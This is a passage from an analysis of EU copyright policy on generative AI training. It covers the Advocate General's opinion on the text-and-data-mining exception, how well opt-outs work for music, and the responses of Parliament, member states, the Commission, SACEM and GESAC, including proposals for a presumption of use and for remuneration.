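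*The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026), a critique by a competition lawyer, sets out some of the economic premises behind the opinion. One is that copyright does not protect against competition as such. This is the obvious reply to the functional substitution argument. If the judges accept it, the Deezer and Goldmedia figures lose most of their legal force, however accurate they are.

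Szpunar also accepts two premises that are more favourable to creators, that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. Since he still finds the test satisfied, he must regard a loss of licence fees as compatible with normal exploitation, at least where rightholders can opt out.

He also wrote that individual licensing would involve considerable transaction costs. That is plainly true for a developer who has to find the owners of millions of web pages, but it is less convincing for music, where collecting societies exist to spare users such negotiations and SACEM can license the works of most French songwriters in a single contract. Schrepel notes that Szpunar himself thought a tariff might be preferable to bilateral licensing where these costs are high.

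Under Article 4, the permission still requires lawful access and respect for opt-outs. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, on Szpunar's reading, the lawful access condition rules out getting round technical protection and using obviously illegal sources, including shadow libraries (unauthorised online collections of books and articles). Opt-outs for online content must be machine-readable. If the Court adopted this reading, SACEM would lose the argument that Article 4 never covered training but could still argue that its works are reserved. On the separate question of chatbot answers, Szpunar advised that Google may infringe the publishers' right if Gemini gets past a paywall or similar barrier, or if its answer reuses an article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original.

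The opinion contained points that each side could quote. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) treated it as a defeat for the company because of what it said about chatbot answers. According to AFP's *IA* (2026), a Google spokesman stressed that Szpunar "recognises" that EU law allows training on publicly accessible information. The spokesman did not mention that rightsholders have reserved much of this material from text and data mining.

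### How much weight the opinion can bear

The judges can reject the opinion, though AFP reported that they follow such opinions most of the time and would probably rule within six months. Szpunar also warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional and that he might refine them in later cases. Those questions include training, the issue that matters most to SACEM.

His advice on admissibility reduces their weight further. If the judges follow it, they will dismiss the training questions without ruling on whether Article 4 covers training. Developers would have a detailed opinion in their favour, which national courts would probably take seriously. But a French or German judge could still disagree with it or refer a better-suited case to the Court of Justice.

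Six months before the opinion, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, urged the Court to be cautious. The Court is sitting as a Grand Chamber, a larger formation of judges used for important cases. The dispute concerns a press publisher's right and an article about dolphins, which makes it an odd case for deciding what songwriters, photographers and novelists may demand from every AI developer in Europe.

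Schrepel objects to the opinion's evidence. He counted 34 points in the opinion that make claims about the market and found that 18 cite no source. None of the 34 cites a competition authority, although five such authorities have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020. He does not say that this makes the premises wrong, and he considers several of them standard.

He mainly disputes Szpunar's claim that publishers are in "a strong bargaining position" towards chatbot providers because the chatbots need their articles. Szpunar had himself observed that Google uses the same bots for its search engine and for Gemini, so a publisher that blocks them may also disappear from search results. A publisher is hardly in a strong position if refusing means losing most of its readers, while a chatbot provider that loses one newspaper can use another.

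This criticism concerns articles that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question, and only part of it applies to training. Google offers a separate control, Google-Extended, that lets websites refuse the use of their content for training Gemini while staying in its search engine. A developer that has already trained on a song also no longer needs it, which if anything leaves the songwriter in a weaker position than the newspaper. But the criticism is relevant to the third step of the test, because Szpunar could call the prejudice to rightholders reasonable partly because they can refuse. That reasoning holds only if they can refuse without excessive harm to themselves and developers respect the refusal.

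## The opt-out in practice and what lawmakers have concluded

An opt-out protects a songwriter only if the program copying her lyrics can detect it and the company running that program obeys it. She also needs a way to find out when the company doesn't. All of this is doubtful for music, mainly because most copies of a song are on websites that neither the songwriter nor SACEM controls.

### Getting the reservation to the crawler

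SACEM's 2023 declaration covers its whole repertoire. But a crawler that copies a page of lyrics does not encounter the declaration, and usually nothing on the page shows that the songwriter belongs to SACEM. To comply, a developer would have to recognise the songs in its data and check each one against SACEM's catalogue. The AI providers that French societies notified can hardly claim they were unaware, but they could argue that a letter is not machine-readable, which Advocate General Szpunar thinks an opt-out for online content must be.

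A website's terms of use are closer to where the copying happens. Recital 18 of the 2019 directive mentions them among machine-readable means of reserving rights, but the Hamburg appeal court rejected a picture agency's written reservation because it judged machine-readability by the technology available in 2021. A language model can now read a page of terms and usually tell whether they forbid mining, so the same reservation might count as machine-readable today. Developers would then have to interpret legal prose on millions of websites, much of it vague.

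The usual signal is robots.txt, a text file in which a website's operator lists the crawlers that may visit and the pages they may copy. It costs almost nothing, and crawlers can follow it without interpreting anything. But operators adopted it in the 1990s to manage search engines, and it applies to web addresses rather than works. Operators who block crawlers by name will miss new ones until they hear of them. They also cannot use the file to refuse training while staying in a search engine unless the search company offers a separate control, as Google does.

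Suppose a composer blocks every AI crawler from her own website. A licensed lyrics site shows the same words and admits all crawlers because it wants visitors, and a fan has typed the chorus into a forum. A developer that obeys all three sites' robots.txt files still gets the lyrics. Instructions embedded in a file would remain in copies of that file, but not in the chorus the fan typed out.

A registry could deal with this. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) describes a study of one that would use digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the content. A developer could compare the material it collected with the registered fingerprints, regardless of where it found that material. Fingerprinting works better for recordings than for compositions because a new performance of a song produces different audio, although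 text matching could identify the lyrics.

A registry could also conflict with the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which bars countries from making protection depend on formalities such as registration. If developers could treat every unregistered work as free to use, registration would come close to being such a formality. The Commission says it wants a solution that does not circumvent the Convention.

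### Finding out whether anyone obeyed

Robots.txt is a request, and a crawler can ignore it. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to use crawlers that respect robots.txt and other opt-out signals that standards bodies adopt or stakeholders agree on at EU level. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused when the Commission published the code in July 2025. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, checks whether providers comply with the AI Act's copyright duties, whether or not they have signed the code. Its enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026.

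Providers must also publish a summary of their training material, but it contains little information about individual songs. Under the European Commission's template, large providers list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, and smaller ones list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A composer might learn that a company crawled a popular lyrics site, but not whether it kept her song. If her own website falls below the cut-off, it will not be listed. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer rightholders' questions about particular domains.

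That leaves the model's output as evidence. GESAC told the Commission that some of its members had found lyrics in "almost every" language model they tested. This is good evidence that developers used the songs but weaker evidence that they ignored opt-outs, because a model may have learned a lyric from an old dataset or from a copy not covered by an opt-out. This kind of evidence is also unavailable for songs that a model does not repeat.

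The opt-out may not apply to copying done for training outside the EU. *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a speech in which the German justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, said that the Munich Regional Court had applied US law to training in the United States in *GEMA v. Suno*, a case against an American music generator. US law has no equivalent of Article 4(3), so a European opt-out does not decide whether that copying was lawful. According to the AI Act's preamble, providers that sell in the EU should follow the Act's copyright policy rules wherever they train, but it is disputed whether this extends EU copyright to copies made outside the EU.

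### The developers' case

Developers reply that these are reasons to repair the opt-out, which was half of the 2019 bargain that Parliament and the Council kept in the AI Act. A company that planned its European business around that bargain has some reason to object if lawmakers now withdraw the permission to mine text and data but keep the duties that came with it.

They also argue that nobody could license everything. Copyright arises automatically, so it covers forum posts, product reviews and recipes as well as songs. Most people who write such posts, reviews and recipes belong to no collecting society, and many are impossible to trace. Requiring permission for each work would therefore rule out using much of the public web, whatever developers were willing to pay. Large companies could license a few big catalogues, but a start-up might be unable to afford any, so a rule meant to restrain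 the largest developers could protect them from competition.

Developers' proposed remedy is a small set of standard signals that every crawler can read. In autumn 2026 the trade association CCIA Europe argued for keeping the exception, as did the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, in a paper funded by Meta. Meta relies on the exception, so the paper is best read as advocacy, but its practical points still need a response.

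Creators answer that the exception was supposed to give them an effective way to opt out. Standard opt-out signals would help a newspaper that publishes on its own website far more than a songwriter whose lyrics appear on many sites, and they would do nothing about songs already used in training. Untraceable authors are a problem mainly outside music, which suggests that a single rule for all works may be the wrong design.

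Requiring permission would not make unauthorised use easier to prove, though. A company that ignores an opt-out could just as easily ignore a duty to obtain a licence, and the composer would still have to show that it had used her song. This is probably why creators' groups have focused more on changing the burden of proof than on abolishing the opt-out.

### What Parliament and the member states concluded

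By late 2026, many European lawmakers agreed that current law serves creators badly, but neither Parliament nor the Commission had adopted the stronger claim that Article 4 does not cover training.

Governments moved gradually towards legislation. The Council of the EU's rotating presidency collected member states' views for the Council's *Policy questionnaire on the relationship between generative Artificial Intelligence and copyright* (2024). Denmark asked them further questions during its presidency in 2025. According to the Council's *Policy questionnaire regarding lessons learned on Article 15 of the CDSM Directive* (2025), most of the states that replied wanted immediate further action, while a few urged caution. Some said it was still legally uncertain which copyright-relevant acts occur in training, distributing and running a model.

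The Danish paper listed seven possible changes, including legislation on those acts, collective licensing and a presumption of use. Denmark offered them as options drawn from the discussion, so the list does not show that most governments supported any one of them.

Parliament went further on 10 March 2026, adopting a resolution by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Initiative Urheberrecht (2026). The rapporteur, Axel Voss, had endorsed the study arguing that training is not text and data mining, but the resolution does not say this. The resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026), notes "ambiguities" in how the 2019 directive applies to training and asks for swift clarification. It recalls that exceptions must satisfy the three-step test but does not find that training fails it.

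Parliament was much firmer about the law's results, calling current copyright law "insufficient" for licensing works to generative AI and asking for an additional legal framework. It described existing opt-outs as often impractical and said there was evidence that AI providers had widely disregarded them. But it also told the Commission to assess the existing rules "without presupposing the need for legislative revision". The resolution does not bind the Commission, and its mixed wording leaves room to take either course.

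The European Parliament wants rightholders to stay free to refuse and to set their own price. It encourages voluntary collective licences for each sector and asks the Commission to look for a way of paying for past uses. It opposes a global licence that would let developers pay a flat rate for all training. This is close to what SACEM wants, since SACEM negotiates prices and has little to gain from a tariff set by someone else.

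Parliament proposed that the EU Intellectual Property Office manage a list of exclusions in a few standard formats, without invalidating earlier refusals. GESAC opposes a central opt-out registry, which it thinks would add complexity and delay without stopping unauthorised use. GESAC's concern about compliance is reasonable, but a registry that recognises songs by their content would solve the problem of copies on other people's websites, which no other form of reservation does. A better opt-out would also make the exception easier to defend, which is a risk for creators.

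### The Commission's initiative and GESAC's demands

In its reply to Parliament, the European Commission continued to treat Article 4 as the starting point and left the article's interpretation to the Court of Justice. It promised to examine the mining exceptions when it reviews the 2019 directive and to explore whether creators need additional measures. In 2026 it issued a call for evidence on a "targeted initiative" for copyright. The options were better information for rightholders about how their works are used, mediation or arbitration to help them reach licences, and new measures to secure payment.

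GESAC answered on 24 June that mediation would be useless without clearer rights, since a developer that denies needing a licence has little reason to settle on a price. It asked for a new law rather than a reopening of the 2019 directive, on the grounds that the directive does not cover every use a generative service makes of works, such as retrieving a text to answer a question. GESAC probably also has a tactical reason, since amending Article 4 would give lawmakers an opportunity to include AI training expressly, and creators would then permanently lose the argument that the exception does not cover it.

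The new law GESAC wants would apply EU copyright to every generative service available in the EU, wherever the provider trained it. It would also entitle creators to payment for AI output even when nobody can recognise an individual work in it. Both the AI company and the platforms, broadcasters and venues that use the output would have to pay. GESAC reasons that all output "necessarily uses and embodies protected works". This would extend copyright a long way, since much generated music reproduces nothing original from any particular song. GESAC seems aware of the difficulty, because it proposes a new exploitation right as an alternative.

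In its response to the call, Initiative Urheberrecht expected the Commission's proposal in the first quarter of 2027. According to Cornelißen, by late November 2026 the Commission's work programme scheduled the package for the second quarter of 2027. Parliament and the Council would then have to negotiate it, so a new law is unlikely to help SACEM's members soon.

### A presumption that the work was used

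France has been considering a quicker remedy. A bill by the senator Laure Darcos, which reached the National Assembly on 19 November 2026, would create a presumption of use in French law. A rightholder would need to produce some indication, from a system's development, deployment or output, that made the use of her work likely. The provider would then have to prove that it had not used the work.

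If a chatbot completed an obscure verse by a SACEM member, for instance, SACEM could submit the answer to a court and the company would have to produce its records. At present, SACEM must prove what is in a dataset that only the company can see. The change might matter more outside court, because a developer that expects to have to disclose its records has a reason to negotiate first.

The presumption would establish that a developer used a song, but not that it broke the law. The developer could still argue that Article 4 permitted the copying, and SACEM would respond that it had reserved its rights. The bill would strengthen the claim that SACEM's works are reserved, but it would not resolve the dispute about the exception's scope. It also would not obviously help with training in the United States if a French court applied American law to the copying, as the Munich court did.

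Developers can fairly object that the presumption may be hard to rebut. Article 4 lets them keep copies only as long as the mining requires, so a company that deleted its files on time may have destroyed the evidence that would clear it. A record of fingerprints could solve this for future models, but not for old ones. Courts would also have to decide how strong an indication must be, since indications could range from a verse repeated word for word, which is persuasive, to a generated song that merely sounds French, which is almost no evidence.

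Parliament's version depends more on the provider's conduct. The presumption would apply if a provider had not fully met its transparency obligations, including an itemised list of the protected works it used. GESAC would also apply it to services that refuse to cooperate in good faith with collecting societies. Both versions are fairer than a general presumption because a provider could avoid them by disclosing enough, though an itemised list covering billions of web pages would be hard to produce.

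### Germany's appeals and the choice facing SACEM

In May 2026, Austria, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Portugal, Slovenia, Slovakia and Spain raised the subject with the EU's culture ministers in a note, *On the necessity of assessing the EU copyright legal framework* (Council of the EU, 2026). *AI and Copyright* (Szczepanski, 2026) reported that France played little part in the debate and that its culture minister did not attend. This was surprising, since SACEM and the Darcos bill are both French.

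France joined Germany's call for legislation in the autumn. By 17 November, ten countries besides Germany backed the call, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026). When the ministers met three days later, fourteen did, including France, Poland and Spain. Hesse (2026) noted in *KI und Urheberrecht* that the appeal imposed no duties on AI providers, since only the Commission could start the legislative process. Schlinger (2026) reported in *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung* that GESAC called the appeal a strong signal and that GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, welcomed progress against the "theft" of protected content.

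In early December thirteen countries, again led by Germany, asked for a revision of EU copyright rules that would oblige AI companies to pay creators, according to Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026). Teraz.sk's *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026) reported that they urged the Commission to consider a statutory right to remuneration when someone uses a work to develop AI. A right to payment differs from a right to refuse, because lawmakers can require companies to pay for a use that remains lawful. Supporting the appeal therefore does not commit a government to the view that Article 4 excludes training.

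Germany's proposal to the Commission shows how such a right might work. As Cornelißen describes it from press reports, generative AI providers would pay when their systems produce content in the EU, and collecting societies would distribute the money. Because payment would depend on output, no one would have to prove which works a company used or where it trained its models. But it is unclear which output competes with human works, and the German government itself warned that new rules could make AI models more expensive or less available. Collecting societies, which had promoted similar ideas, would administer a large new income and deduct their costs from it.

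Under the scheme, only rightholders who released their works for training without charge would share in the money, while those who opted out would continue to negotiate their own licences. Unless SACEM withdrew its opt-out, its members would get nothing from the common fund and would depend on the licences it could sell. A songwriter whose work no AI company would license separately might earn more from the fund, while a very successful one might prefer to opt out and negotiate a price.

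SACEM's supervisory commission has advised it to agree on common licensing principles with six other French societies. A developer building a system that handles text, images and music may need permission from several of them, and incompatible terms would support the complaint that licensing is unworkable. Common principles would also make it harder for a developer to use one society's cheap first deal as the benchmark for the rest. SACEM can act on this advice without waiting for the Court of Justice or a new EU law.
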